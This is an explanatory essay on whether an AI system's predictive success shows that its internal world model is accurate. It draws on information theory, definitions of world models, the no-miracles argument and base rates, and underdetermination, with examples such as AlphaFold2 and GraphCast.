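# Does an AI's predictive success show that its model of the world is accurate?

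## What good prediction and an accurate world model each mean

Many AI systems learn by predicting. A language model, for example, repeatedly guesses the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model to improve its guesses. Some of these systems now predict so well that many researchers believe they contain a *world model*: internal states that correspond to states of whatever the system predicts, and that the system uses to compute its output. That belief rests on inferring from good predictions that the system has an accurate model of what produces the observations. This inference can fail, because a system may predict almost perfectly with a model that is wrong or covers only part of the world, or with no model at all. Philosophers of science have long asked when the inference holds, and machine learning researchers have taken up the question more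 recently. The answer depends largely on what "good" and "accurate" mean.

A wrong model of home heating can still give a right prediction. *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) uses interviews with Michigan residents to describe two theories of how a thermostat works. In the feedback theory, which heating engineers consider simplified but essentially correct, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off. In the valve theory, the dial works like a gas pedal, so turning it further makes the furnace burn harder. The residents' furnaces run at a single rate, yet Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans use at least part of the valve theory. That theory correctly predicts that a higher setting uses more fuel, but the real reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its shell. One informant's husband used the feedback theory and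 wrongly concluded that turning the heat down at night saves nothing, since the furnace must later warm everything up again. His model was right about the thermostat but left out how a house loses heat.

### Prediction error and its floor

Prediction error is the distance between a system's predictions and what then happens, averaged over a stated set of cases. For systems that output probabilities, the usual measure is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the system gave to the outcome that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is zero if the system gave that outcome a probability of 1, one bit if it gave 1/2, and about ten bits if it gave 1/1000.

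Let p be the true probabilities and q the system's. Writing q as (q/p) × p splits the average log loss into two terms:

average of −log q(x) = average of −log p(x) + average of log [p(x)/q(x)]

The left side is the expected log loss. The first term on the right is the *entropy* of the data, the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows p exactly. The last term is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of q from p, which is never negative and equals zero only if the two distributions are the same. No model's expected log loss can therefore be lower than the entropy. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) applies this decomposition at every position in a text, with p and q both conditional on the words so far.

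Suppose it rains on 70% of days in some town, and forecasters have no information about which days those will be. A forecaster who always announces 70% has an average loss of 0.88 bits, all of it entropy. One who always announces 50% has an average loss of one bit, made up of the same 0.88 bits of entropy and 0.12 bits of divergence, which is the only part the forecaster could have avoided.

Total loss does not show how much comes from the entropy of language and how much from the model's error. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives the example of a sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A human reader is certain who feared violence, so the answer has zero entropy, and a model that assigns equal probability to the two groups incurs one bit of loss, all of it error. One bit of loss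 on a fair coin toss would be all entropy. The paper uses a formula for the loss of the Chinchilla language models in which a constant of 1.61 represents the entropy of language. Increasing both model size and data tenfold roughly halves the rest of the loss, so a small drop in total loss can be a large reduction in error.

The floor on prediction error also depends on what the predictor can see. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that the entropy of the next token never rises, and typically falls, as the predictor sees more of the preceding text. "Perfect prediction" therefore means perfect for a given set of inputs, and a system that sees more of the same text may have a lower floor.

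Zero divergence guarantees that the system gives the right probability to every observation that the tested distribution can produce, but it does not settle how the system behaves on inputs that the distribution never produces. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on strings made of some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. In such data an *a* never follows a *b*, so a prompt such as *abaa* has probability zero, and the model's response to it does not affect the loss. When the researchers gave the model prompts of this kind, its completions still balanced the two letters in 43.7% of cases. Two further models, one with helpful extra training data and one with poisoned data, reached the same minimal test loss but balanced the letters at very different rates. Reizinger and colleagues attribute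 the 43.7% to *inductive bias*, a learner's tendency to settle on certain kinds of function when the data fit several.

Zero divergence also doesn't show which *latent variables*, or unobserved variables, help produce the data. For example, a machine might pick one of two bent coins at random every morning and flip it once. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The flips have the same statistics as those of a single fair coin, so a predictor that gives heads a probability of 1/2 every day has zero divergence whether the machine holds one fair coin or two bent ones. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits incompatible accounts.

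If two neural networks give exactly the same probabilities on every input, a theorem guarantees that their internal representations match up to an invertible linear transformation. The theorem covers a broad class of networks, including GPT-style language models, provided that the representations span the whole space available to them. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this guarantee fails when the predictions are only nearly equal. However small a divergence one chooses, there are two networks whose predictions are at least that close but whose representations no linear transformation can line up. They found something similar in practice among image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures, where networks that performed similarly well had dissimilar representations.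 The predictions of trained networks are only ever close, so the exact guarantee does not apply to them. Even the exact theorem only relates one network to another, so two identical predictors for the coin machine would have matching internal states, but none of those states would need to correspond to a coin.

### Four senses of "accurate"

"World model" has no agreed meaning, so neither does "accurate world model". *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, opens with this problem and then uses a standard formal picture from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by acting. At each moment the world is in some *state*, the facts that determine how it will behave next. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the agent's action. The agent sees only an observation that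 depends on the state, and must infer the rest. A model of such a world can be right in one respect and wrong in another, and at least four respects are worth naming separately.

The solar system makes it easy to tell good prediction from an accurate world model. Melanie Mitchell's essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* uses it to explain a spectrum of models proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT. The spectrum runs from a lookup table through a map and an orrery (a clockwork model of the planets) to a full simulator.

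A model has the right **present state** if it places each planet where it is now. It has the right **relations among states** if it preserves which positions are near each other, which lie between others and which are alike, even under unfamiliar labels, as a star chart does when printed upside down in a foreign language. It has the right **transition function** if it carries today's positions to tomorrow's, as an orrery (a geared model of the solar system) does but a map doesn't. It has the right **causal mechanism** if it contains the parts and forces that produce the motion. Mitchell tests for this by asking how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun's mass were five percent greater, which can be worked out with a simulator that includes gravity but not with an orrery.

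Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, uses the history of astronomy to illustrate different degrees of understanding, all of which can support successful prediction. Tycho Brahe could predict planetary positions by interpolating between careful observations. Johannes Kepler derived the positions from an elliptical model but took the ellipse as given, and Newton then derived the ellipse from a force law.

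A model can be accurate in some of the four senses but not others, and meeting a more demanding sense does not guarantee meeting a less demanding one. Someone who has Newton's laws but the wrong starting position for Mars will misplace Mars. The valve theorist reads the dial and the room temperature correctly, and correctly associates higher settings with higher fuel use, but is wrong about the mechanism and about the transition, since turning the dial to maximum does not make the furnace run harder.

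The Shanghai team make a related distinction between models for predicting and models for understanding. They argue that a video generator may produce very realistic futures and still be unreliable for controlling a robot if it fails to track hidden state or the effects of an *intervention*, when something sets a variable from outside. They hold that for physical systems, understanding should come first and prediction should serve it. One can accept the distinction without accepting this view about what engineers should build.

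### A definition by internal states

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer criteria that an experimenter can check. Their example is a hypothetical network that controls a robot vacuum cleaner.

Start with the world, W, here a real living room. An *observation function* α turns the world into input data; here a camera turns the room into images. The network f turns the input into output, here commands to the motors. Now cut the network at an intermediate layer, so that f becomes two functions in a row: f₁ from the input to that layer's activations (the numbers it passes on), and f₂ from the activations to the output. Finally take M, a simplified version of the world, such as a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it, and let φ be the function that takes the real room to its floor plan. The activations contain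 the world model M if there is a simple function g for which

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w) for every state w of the world.

In other words, drawing the floor plan from the room itself gives the same result as photographing the room, running the first part of the network on the photograph, and applying g to the output.

The function g is in effect a *probe*, a simple, usually linear function that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. For example, Radford and colleagues reported in 2017 that a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had a single neuron whose activation tracked the reviewer's sentiment. In this case, M is the sentiment, and g takes only that neuron's activation as input.

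The requirement that g be simple matters because every network would otherwise qualify. One could pick any g, call its output M, and define φ as whatever makes the equation true. A very complex g might also do the interesting computation itself, so its success would reveal little about the network. The function φ has to be simple too. For a messy real world, Li and colleagues settle for "human-interpretable", which they admit is vague.

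Further conditions exclude several trivial cases that would otherwise qualify. A world model counts as *learned* only if no comparably simple function can compute M directly from the input. This condition is stricter than it looks, because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of some facts about the world. Floris Takens proved that, for a system with n dimensions, a window of 2n + 1 successive readings of one quantity contains an image of the full state under mild conditions. So a network that takes in such windows may seem to have reconstructed a hidden system when it has only preserved its input.

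A world model is *emergent* if no simple function computes M from the output. This condition excludes unsurprising cases, such as a network trained to label sentiment that represents sentiment. A world model is *causal* if some varying aspect of the output depends on the activations through M. Otherwise, the floor plan might be encoded in one half of the activations while the rest of the network uses only the other half. A world model may also be only *local*, meaning that it is present for some states of the world and not for others. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most we can hope for in general-purpose systems.

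Their example of success without a model is a program that predicts the next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. It never errs, yet they find it unhelpful to say that the program has a model of the game. The program doesn't meet their conditions for having one. Its only intermediate state between input and output is the number of the matching row. Turning that number into a board takes a function as long as the table, so g is not simple. If the row is instead coded as a vector with one entry per row, a linear function can produce any board from any row. But it could do so equally well if the rows were in random order, and Li and colleagues suggest this kind of comparison with a random function to expose such cases. Reading the board from the program's output breaks the condition for emergence. Reading it from the input breaks the condition for learning, because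 the list of moves already records who took which square.

Freeborn reaches the same conclusion by arguing that a hypothesis captures a real pattern only if it compresses the data, meaning that the hypothesis and whatever it leaves unexplained together take fewer bits to write down than the raw data. A lookup table saves no bits, and it grows with the number of cases, whereas a statement of the rules would not.

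Li and colleagues deliberately cover only how states are represented and leave the effects of actions to future work. A network that meets all their conditions can therefore have the present state right, and the relations right as far as M preserves them, but the conditions don't establish whether its transition function or causal mechanism is correct.

### A definition by behaviour

Other researchers define a world model by what a system does and ignore its internals. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers worlds with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games or a street grid. A sequence predictor *recovers* such a world, on their definition, if it can generate exactly the sequences the rules allow from every valid state, whatever route led there. They prove that this is equivalent to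 getting the set of allowed next moves exactly right at every valid state, again by every route. A table that listed exactly the legal tic-tac-toe moves after every legal sequence would meet this definition.

This standard demands more than low error on a test set, because it covers every state that the rules can reach, however rare. A predictor can also come close to meeting it without tracking the state at all. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the grid is full. A guesser that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move unless that column is full. With columns 1,000 disks high, its predictions are valid in more than 99% of all states.

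Definitions based on behaviour and definitions based on internal states can disagree about the same system. The perfect table has a world model under the first kind but not the second. A network trained on the board game Othello is close to the reverse case. Li and colleagues note that researchers found a representation of the board inside it, but also that it relies on various brittle heuristics to choose its predictions. On their reading, such a network has a world model that explains only part of what it does.

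## The argument from predictive success to accuracy

Neither kind of definition explains how good predictions on a limited set of cases could show that a system meets it. Philosophers of science have long faced the same problem with scientific theories. Scientific realists hold that well-confirmed theories are typically approximately true. Their main argument is the *no-miracles argument*, which Hilary Putnam put forward in 1975. Putnam argued that science's extremely good predictions would be a miracle if scientific theories were not at least approximately true. Realists usually give most weight to novel predictions, those about phenomena that a theory was not designed to fit.

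In this form the argument is an inference to the best explanation, and it has a logical gap. Even if true theories tend to succeed, a successful theory may still be false, just as a street may be wet because of a burst pipe and not rain. Some philosophers therefore restate the argument in terms of probability. *The Probabilistic No-Miracle Argument* examines this version. The premises are that an approximately true theory is very likely to predict successfully and that a false theory is very unlikely to. The conclusion is that a successful theory is very likely to be approximately true.

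### Base rates

That conclusion does not follow from the premises. Colin Howson pointed this out in 2000, and his *Exhuming the no-miracles argument* (2013) defended the objection against a later attempt to save the argument. The mistake is the *base-rate fallacy*, and *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?* (Nyström 2025) illustrates it with a medical test. Suppose that one person in a thousand has a disease. The test always detects it, but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among a thousand people, about 51 will test positive and only one of them will be ill, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. *On No Miracles and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Dyck 2023) reports that people in psychological studies most often put this chance at 95%, which would be right only if half the population were ill.

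For theories, the base rate is the share of proposed theories that are approximately true. If true theories succeed 90% of the time and false ones 10%, but only one theory in a hundred is true, then a successful theory has about an 8% chance of being true. Realists cannot assume a higher base rate, because that is what their opponents dispute. The opponents' reason, as Dieks gives it, is that countless hypotheses may fit the same data, including many that no human will ever think of, so scientists would be lucky to hit on the true one.

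Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed a repair in 2018, which Nyström defends. They start from how often theories in a whole field succeed, not from one theory that is already known to have succeeded. Let *p* be the share of theories in the field that are approximately true, *a* the success rate of true theories, *b* the success rate of false ones, and *r* the success rate of all theories together. Every successful theory is either true or false, so

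r = a × p + b × (1 − p)

and therefore, as long as *a* is greater than *b*,

p = (r − b) / (a − b).

Scientists can in principle observe *r*. Anyone who also accepts values for *a* and *b* is committed to a value for *p*. Because *a* cannot exceed 1, *p* is at least *r* − *b*.

If *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.3, the base rate is (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25. Out of a thousand theories, 250 are true and 225 of those succeed, while 750 are false and 75 of those succeed. So 225 of the 300 successful theories, or 75%, are true. The argument can therefore work even in a field where most theories fail.

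If false theories instead succeed 25% of the time and the other two rates stay the same, the base rate falls to 0.05 / 0.65, or about 0.08. Out of a thousand theories, about 77 are true, and they account for about 69 of the 300 successes, so a successful theory has a 23% chance of being true. Someone who only counted successes would see no difference between the two fields, since 30% of theories succeed in both. According to a rule of thumb that Nyström takes from Dawid and Hartmann, a successful theory is more likely true than false only if the overall success rate is more than about twice the success rate of false theories.

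The repair makes the argument valid, but doesn't show that its premises are true. Nyström says explicitly that realists must still justify their values for *a* and *b*. The dispute is now in effect about *b* instead of the base rate. The *pessimistic induction*, which argues from successful past theories that proved false, is also relevant to *b*.

### The argument for AI systems

The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom and colleagues have published two versions of the argument that apply to AI. The earlier one, from 2024, concerns predictive AI systems that scientists use. It replaces "approximately true" with "accurately represents its target" but otherwise keeps the original's form. If accurate systems usually succeed, inaccurate ones rarely do, and enough systems in the field succeed, then a successful system is probably accurate. Rowbottom and colleagues argue that this reasoning is as good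 as the original, not that it is sound. They conclude that anyone who accepts the argument for theories should also accept it for AI, and that finding the AI version absurd is a reason to doubt the original.

A neural network contains no sentences that could be true or false, so the substitution needs some defence. Rowbottom and colleagues compare a network to a map, which can be accurate without being a statement. They also reply to philosophers who hold that nothing represents anything unless someone intends it to. On the leading naturalistic theories of the mind, a brain state can be about something because of its causes, structure or function, without anyone intending it. The same could be true of a state in a network.

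Another worry is that one cannot point to a theory inside a network. One reply is that predictions in ordinary science do not come from isolated theories either. When Urbain Le Verrier predicted Neptune in 1846 from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, he used Newton's law of gravitation, estimates of planetary masses, a model that treated planets as points, and the Titius–Bode law, a numerical pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun. The Titius–Bode law is far from true in general. His success therefore supports the accuracy of the whole apparatus to a considerable degree, but not the accuracy of every part. Likewise, an AI system's predictive success supports the claim that its model is accurate overall, but does not show which internal parts are right.

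Rowbottom and colleagues' main case is AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids. Its first stage compares the sequence with those of related proteins and produces a hypothesis about the structure, including which parts probably lie close together. Its second stage converts this hypothesis into positions in space and repeatedly refines them. In the field's regular prediction contest, AlphaFold2 placed the backbones of proteins with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, roughly the width of an atom, against 2.8 for the runner-up. Without quantifying either judgement, Rowbottom and colleagues find it natural to think that a system with accurate structural hypotheses would predict this well, and implausible that a system would do so if it systematically misrepresented proteins, for instance by violating geometrical constraints.

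AlphaFold2's success is good evidence that it has the relations among parts of a protein right, because a system that got the geometry badly wrong could hardly place the atoms correctly. But its output is a finished structure, not the sequence of movements by which a chain folds. A system could predict the right structure with a false account of folding, or with none. The premise that inaccurate systems rarely succeed is therefore much weaker if "accurate" includes the transition function or the causal mechanism.

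### A weaker conclusion

The later version, in *Explaining AI's successes* (Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel, 2026), concludes only that successful AI systems contain *quasi-representations*, internal items that would count as representations if they were also *about* something. Suppose a weather model computes its forecast from a group of activations that rise and fall with the strength of a storm. A philosopher who denies that a network's states can be about storms could still agree that these activations quasi-represent the storm.

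Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel made the change because a weaker conclusion is easier to defend. The earlier version needed a theory of how a network's states come to be about the world, and philosophers disagree over every such theory. They also note that the new version suits selective realists, who believe in only some parts of successful theories, and even anti-realists, because quasi-representation can be understood in a very minimal sense. They still claim that their argument is as strong as no-miracles reasoning about theories.

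Proponents apply this argument to GraphCast, a Google DeepMind system that learned to forecast weather from historical data. AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026) reports that in 2023 GraphCast outperformed the world's best operational forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 targets and produced a ten-day global forecast in under a minute. It would be odd if nothing inside such a system corresponded to the weather, but it is harder to say what does, and to which features of the atmosphere.

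A conclusion this weak could be called underspecified or trivial, and Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel defend it against both charges. The worry about triviality arises because, without limits like those Li and colleagues set for a world model, every network would qualify. A quasi-representation that passed Li and colleagues' tests would be a substantial finding, but the evidence for it would come from inspecting the network rather than from its success alone.

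Underspecification is harder to deal with. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) interprets quasi-representations as something close to real patterns, or compressed descriptions that capture regularities in data. It argues that because networks are opaque, we can't easily separate a pattern that belongs to the intended target from everything else the network has picked up, so success on new inputs is not evidence that the network has quasi-represented the target. For example, an image classifier that recognises eagles might rely on the blurry backgrounds common in wildlife photographs. That pattern is real, and the classifier would keep succeeding on similar photographs, but the pattern is a feature of the photography rather than of eagles. Success does support the claim that a network has captured some regularity shared by the training and test data, but identifying that regularity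 takes further evidence.

### Selection and training

Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1980 that selection explains the success of science more simply than truth does. Scientists discard theories that fail, so we should expect the surviving ones to succeed. He compared this process to Darwinian evolution. Neural networks are quite literally selected for predictive success. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce prediction error. Developers then compare the trained networks on further data and keep those that do best.

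Jarrett Leplin answered van Fraassen with the example of the Wimbledon tennis tournament. Strict selection explains why the finalists as a group are such good players, but not what makes any one of them so good, which depends on things like technique and fitness. Rowbottom and colleagues apply this to AlphaFold2. Its training explains how DeepMind came to have a successful system, but they want to know what about the trained system makes it succeed. If an identical system had popped into existence on DeepMind's servers with no history, it would predict just as well.

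That seems right, and it shows that some present property of the network must explain its success, but not that this property is accuracy. The tic-tac-toe lookup table would be infallible even if it had appeared by chance, because it lists every case. A network could likewise succeed because of many narrow rules that together cover the test data. The Wimbledon answer therefore shows that selection isn't a complete explanation, but it doesn't establish how many of the selected systems are accurate.

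Dieks gives the selection reply a more exact form. Realists and empiricists (who accept theories only as far as their observable consequences go) can agree about how scientists work: they look for simple hypotheses, reason by analogy and respect the data. Empiricists need only add that this method tends to produce theories that predict well. If the method is responsible for success, then true and false theories that come from it are equally likely to succeed. Writing *M* for the method, *S* for success and *T* for truth, this means

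P(S | T, M) = P(S | not T, M), and so P(T | S, M) = P(T | M).

Success then does not change the probability of truth. In the earlier formula, *a* equals *b* and *p* becomes zero divided by zero, so even a long record of successes would no longer determine the base rate.

For a network, *M* is training on many examples and then testing on more of the same kind. Developers designed this method to produce low error on such examples, and it doesn't measure accuracy about hidden causes. Exact equality between *a* and *b* is still a strong assumption, because an accurate model might be easier to learn or more reliable on rare cases. Dieks presents the equality as part of the empiricist's outlook, not as something proved. The two rates probably differ less when the test data resemble the training data, since the method then does more to ensure success. A network that also predicts well in conditions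 it never trained on gives stronger evidence of accuracy, for much the same reason that realists value novel predictions.

### Whether networks represent anything

All of this assumes that a network can have accurate or inaccurate contents. In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval doubts that networks with generic designs are scientific representations. Kieval uses the term to mean models that entitle people to reason from them to their targets. Researchers can say what each parameter in an ordinary linear model stands for and work out what would follow if it changed. They normally have no agreed way to interpret the parts of a generic deep network. They feed in data, read off a prediction, which Kieval summarises as "M says that P", and then draw a conclusion about the world.

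Kieval thinks researchers can do better by building knowledge of the subject into the network's design. AlphaFold2's designers, for example, imposed the triangle inequality on the distances it estimates, so that the distance between two amino acids cannot exceed the length of a detour through a third. Any real arrangement in space obeys this rule. Such constraints do not reveal what the network's internal states mean, but Kieval argues that they give researchers some reason, though not a conclusive one, to believe that those states track real structure in proteins. A generic network with the same accuracy would give them less reason to believe this.

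If Kieval is right, two systems with identical prediction error can deserve different degrees of trust. A design that excludes impossible structures also helps with base rates, because it removes many of the inaccurate models that training might otherwise have reached. Generic networks may still have world models in the sense of Li and colleagues, whose definition requires a suitable correspondence but not that any human be able to reason with it. Kieval allows that researchers may find that a network uses information about its target, but objects that this finding explains the network and need not give people a usable model of the world.

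By contrast, Duede (2023) argues in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that deep networks do represent their targets, since their inputs and outputs stand for features of a real system, but that in general they do so only as highly idealized models. Duede compares such models with lattice gas automata, which physicists have used to simulate fluids on a two-dimensional grid in discrete time steps. The automata reproduce large-scale flow patterns, but someone who took the grid literally would draw false conclusions about what fluids are made of. Duede sees no good general reason to believe that a network's units and layers correspond to particular parts of the target in any finer detail.

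One of Duede's cases is a network that predicts the formation enthalpy of materials, the heat absorbed or released when a compound forms from its elements. The researchers who built it reported that its first layer grouped elements by their place in the periodic table, and that later layers reflected more of the interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of the domain. Duede objects that they assumed what they meant to show, that the layers have contents of this kind. The objection is fair to the extent that a grouping can appear in the activations without affecting the prediction. But if the grouping was not already in the input, and changing it changed the predictions as chemistry would lead one to expect, it would be hard to maintain that the network represented nothing more than its inputs and outputs. Duede's conclusion is about the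 evidence available, and experiments on a network's internal states can add to that evidence.

### Which systems to count

The frequency-based argument needs a *reference class*, the set of theories or systems whose success rate is used as an estimate of *r*. Philosophers have found it hard to establish one even for theories. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender, whom Nyström quotes, think no one can count or even fairly sample all the theories that scientists considered for the mature sciences. Nyström replies that realists don't need an exact number, since a rough range may be enough to put the probability of truth above one half.

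AI systems are easier to count, but choosing which ones to count is no easier. One could count every network that a laboratory trains, including failed trial runs and copies saved halfway through training, or only the finished systems that scientists use. Nearly all the finished systems succeed, because developers do not release the others. Suppose that 95% of them succeed. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, the formula then gives an impossible base rate of 1.06, because those values of *a* and *b* come from a wider class. Among systems already strictly selected for success, inaccurate ones succeed nearly as often as accurate ones, so *b* must be higher. A high success rate among released systems therefore adds little to the argument. A prediction contest like the one AlphaFold2 won provides a better class, because all the entrants face the same proteins and the failures stay on record.

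Dawid and Hartmann also treat each new theory as a random pick from its field. *An argument against global no miracles arguments* (Boge, 2018) questions whether the success of other theories in a field says anything about a new one. In Boge's example, we know that some weather forecasters in ancient Greece have been fairly successful, and then meet one we know nothing about. Boge thinks we may reasonably stay sceptical until we learn whether the newcomer uses similar methods. Nyström answers that if we really know nothing else, the group's record is the best guide we have, and that anyone with a reason to treat the newcomer differently should give it. We usually have such reasons with AI systems, because researchers know the architecture and the training data. AlphaFold2, for example, had geometry built into it, so it was not a random pick from the class of protein predictors. Such information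 may raise or lower the estimate, but it makes a success rate alone less useful than it first appears.

Boge adds a limit on the base rate that doesn't depend on counting successes. Nuclear physicists use several models of the atomic nucleus that all predict successfully but contradict one another, for instance on whether the particles in the nucleus interact strongly or hardly at all. If a field's theories fall into five mutually incompatible groups, and nothing favours one group over another, the chance that a given theory is true is at most one in five, so the base rate can't be 0.25, as it was in the first calculation. With *a* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.3, a base rate of at most 0.2 means that false theories must succeed at least 15% of the time, and a successful theory has at most a 60% chance of being true. Nyström accepts the arithmetic and concludes that, in such a field, we should give up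 the premise that false theories rarely succeed.

### How often inaccurate systems succeed

The argument about AI depends on the same premise, that inaccurate systems rarely predict well. Even an empiricist can grant that accurate systems usually predict well, and researchers can count successes. But a record of successes doesn't show how many came from systems with a wrong model or none. That number depends on what counts as success. In the tall version of Connect-4 that Vafa and colleagues describe, even random guessers nearly always make legal moves, so doing the same is no evidence that a system tracks the board. A more demanding test, or one in unfamiliar conditions, would exclude more inaccurate systems, so passing it would be better evidence of an accurate model.

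Nobody can directly measure how often false theories about the real world succeed, because that would require an independent list of which theories are true. Researchers who study neural networks can avoid this problem by simulating a world whose rules they write. They can train networks on data from that world, select the ones that predict well and check how many have the rules wrong. Experiments with simulated planetary orbits, where the researchers know the force law in advance, test the premise in this way.

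## How different models can make the same predictions

An inaccurate system can succeed because incompatible models often make the same predictions, as the machine with one fair coin and the machine with two bent coins did. Philosophers call this underdetermination, a term that covers several distinct problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* separates deciding which belief to give up after a prediction fails from deciding which theory to accept when several fit the evidence. For the second problem, it matters whether new evidence could ever settle the choice.

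### Failed predictions, permanent rivals and temporary ones

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that scientists can never test a hypothesis in isolation, because they need other assumptions to derive a prediction from it, for example about how their instruments work. If the prediction fails, at least one of these beliefs is false, but the failure does not show which. Philosophers call this view *holism*. When Uranus deviated from the orbit predicted by Newton's theory, Le Verrier kept the theory, gave up the assumption that the Sun had only seven planets, and predicted Neptune. Astronomers tried the same with Mercury, whose orbit also deviated from Newton's predictions, by proposing an unseen planet called Vulcan. But this time Newton's theory was wrong, and the deviation had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general relativity.

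Holism makes failed predictions hard to interpret, and successful ones are hard to interpret too, because a rival theory may have predicted the same things. Some rivals can never be ruled out, because they agree with the theory about every possible observation. Van Fraassen's example is Newton's belief that the universe as a whole is at rest. Newton's laws predict the same observations if the whole universe drifts at a constant velocity, so no evidence could show that he was right.

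The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks examples like this are harmless. Someone has added a claim to a theory that, according to the theory itself, nobody could have evidence about, so we can drop the claim and keep the rest. John Earman offers more serious cases. One replaces Newton's gravitational field with curvature in spacetime. In another, general relativity allows universes with different overall shapes that even an observer who lived forever could not tell apart. *Permanent Underdetermination from Approximate Empirical Equivalence in Field Theory* (2016) adds pairs of theories whose predictions differ by too little for any realistic experiment to detect. For example, the particle that carries a force might have no mass in one theory and a tiny mass in the other. Nobody can dismiss such a pair as one theory in two notations, because the predictions are not quite the same.

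Other rival models agree only about the evidence collected so far. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give an example from epidemics. In a standard model, each infected person initially infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.1 a day whether β is 0.6 and D is 2, or β is 0.2 and D is 10. But the model implies that about 1.5% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case, and about 15% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the fitting algorithm's starting value for D. Later case counts would distinguish the two cases, just as observations of more than one planet can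 distinguish Kepler's ellipses from Newton's law of gravity.

According to *Underdetermination in Classic and Modern Tests of General Relativity* (2023), the classic tests of Einstein's theory cannot distinguish between some rival theories of gravity, but modern tests conceivably could.

### How much to believe

Van Fraassen holds that science aims only at *empirical adequacy*. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things is true, even if what it implies about unobservable things is false. *On Empirical Equivalence and Duality* (2020) quotes his formal version, which requires the theory to have a model with parts that match the structure of everything measurement reports can describe. Someone who believes a theory is empirically adequate can already use it for any prediction or engineering task. Believing that it is also true adds a risk of error and,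 van Fraassen argues, doesn't make the theory more useful.

Critics reply that the same caution should stop us from believing that a theory is empirically adequate, because that belief covers observations nobody has made yet, and theories that fit all the observations so far may disagree about later ones. Van Fraassen accepts this risk as the smallest one that lets us take full advantage of a theory. His standard doesn't require a model to be right about hidden causes, but it is still much stricter than accuracy on a test set. A network with no error on held-out data has been right about one sample of one kind of case, whereas an empirically adequate model would also be right about what people observe when they use it somewhere new.

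Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that philosophers had exaggerated the problem of rival theories that always make the same predictions. New instruments change what we can observe, and the background assumptions we need to derive predictions from any theory change too. Two theories that make the same predictions now may therefore make different ones later, and nobody can know in advance that they won't. Laudan and Leplin added that theories with the same observable consequences can have unequal support. For example, one might follow from a more general theory that has succeeded elsewhere.

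Their opponents answer that eliminating each rival in turn doesn't help much if there is always another. Philip Kitcher responds that we should wait until someone produces a serious rival before we worry. Stanford thinks history gives us reason to worry sooner. The evidence available to followers of Aristotle's mechanics also supported Descartes's, and the evidence available to Descartes's followers also supported Newton's, but in each case nobody had yet thought of the later theory. Stanford infers that our own best theories probably have such *unconceived alternatives*, equally well supported by present evidence. He concedes that the historical record is fallible evidence for this.

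Laudan and Leplin's reply helps less with a trained network than with science. Scientists can build new instruments, but a network that receives only a fixed stream of data cannot widen what it observes. Kitcher's demand for an actual rival is easy to meet, because developers can train the same network again from a different random starting point and see whether the result behaves differently.

### Three causal models of the same data

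The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a correlation between violent video games and aggression in children. The games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may seek out the games, or something else, such as bullying, may cause both. As an invented example, suppose that 45% of children play violent games and are aggressive, 45% don't play and aren't aggressive, 5% play but aren't aggressive, and 5% are aggressive but don't play.

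If X causes Y, a randomly chosen half of the children play, and Y copies X with a 10% chance of error. If Y causes X, Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and X copies Y with a 10% chance of error. If X and Y have a common cause, a hidden variable U is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and X and Y each copy U with an independent 5.3% chance of error. X and Y then agree when both copies are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.947² + 0.053², or about 0.9, as in the first two cases.

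All three models give the same probabilities for the four groups. Each of them therefore predicts Y from X correctly 90% of the time, with an average loss of

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

This is the entropy of Y given X, so no predictor that sees only X can do better. Data from a million more children would not help us choose between the models.

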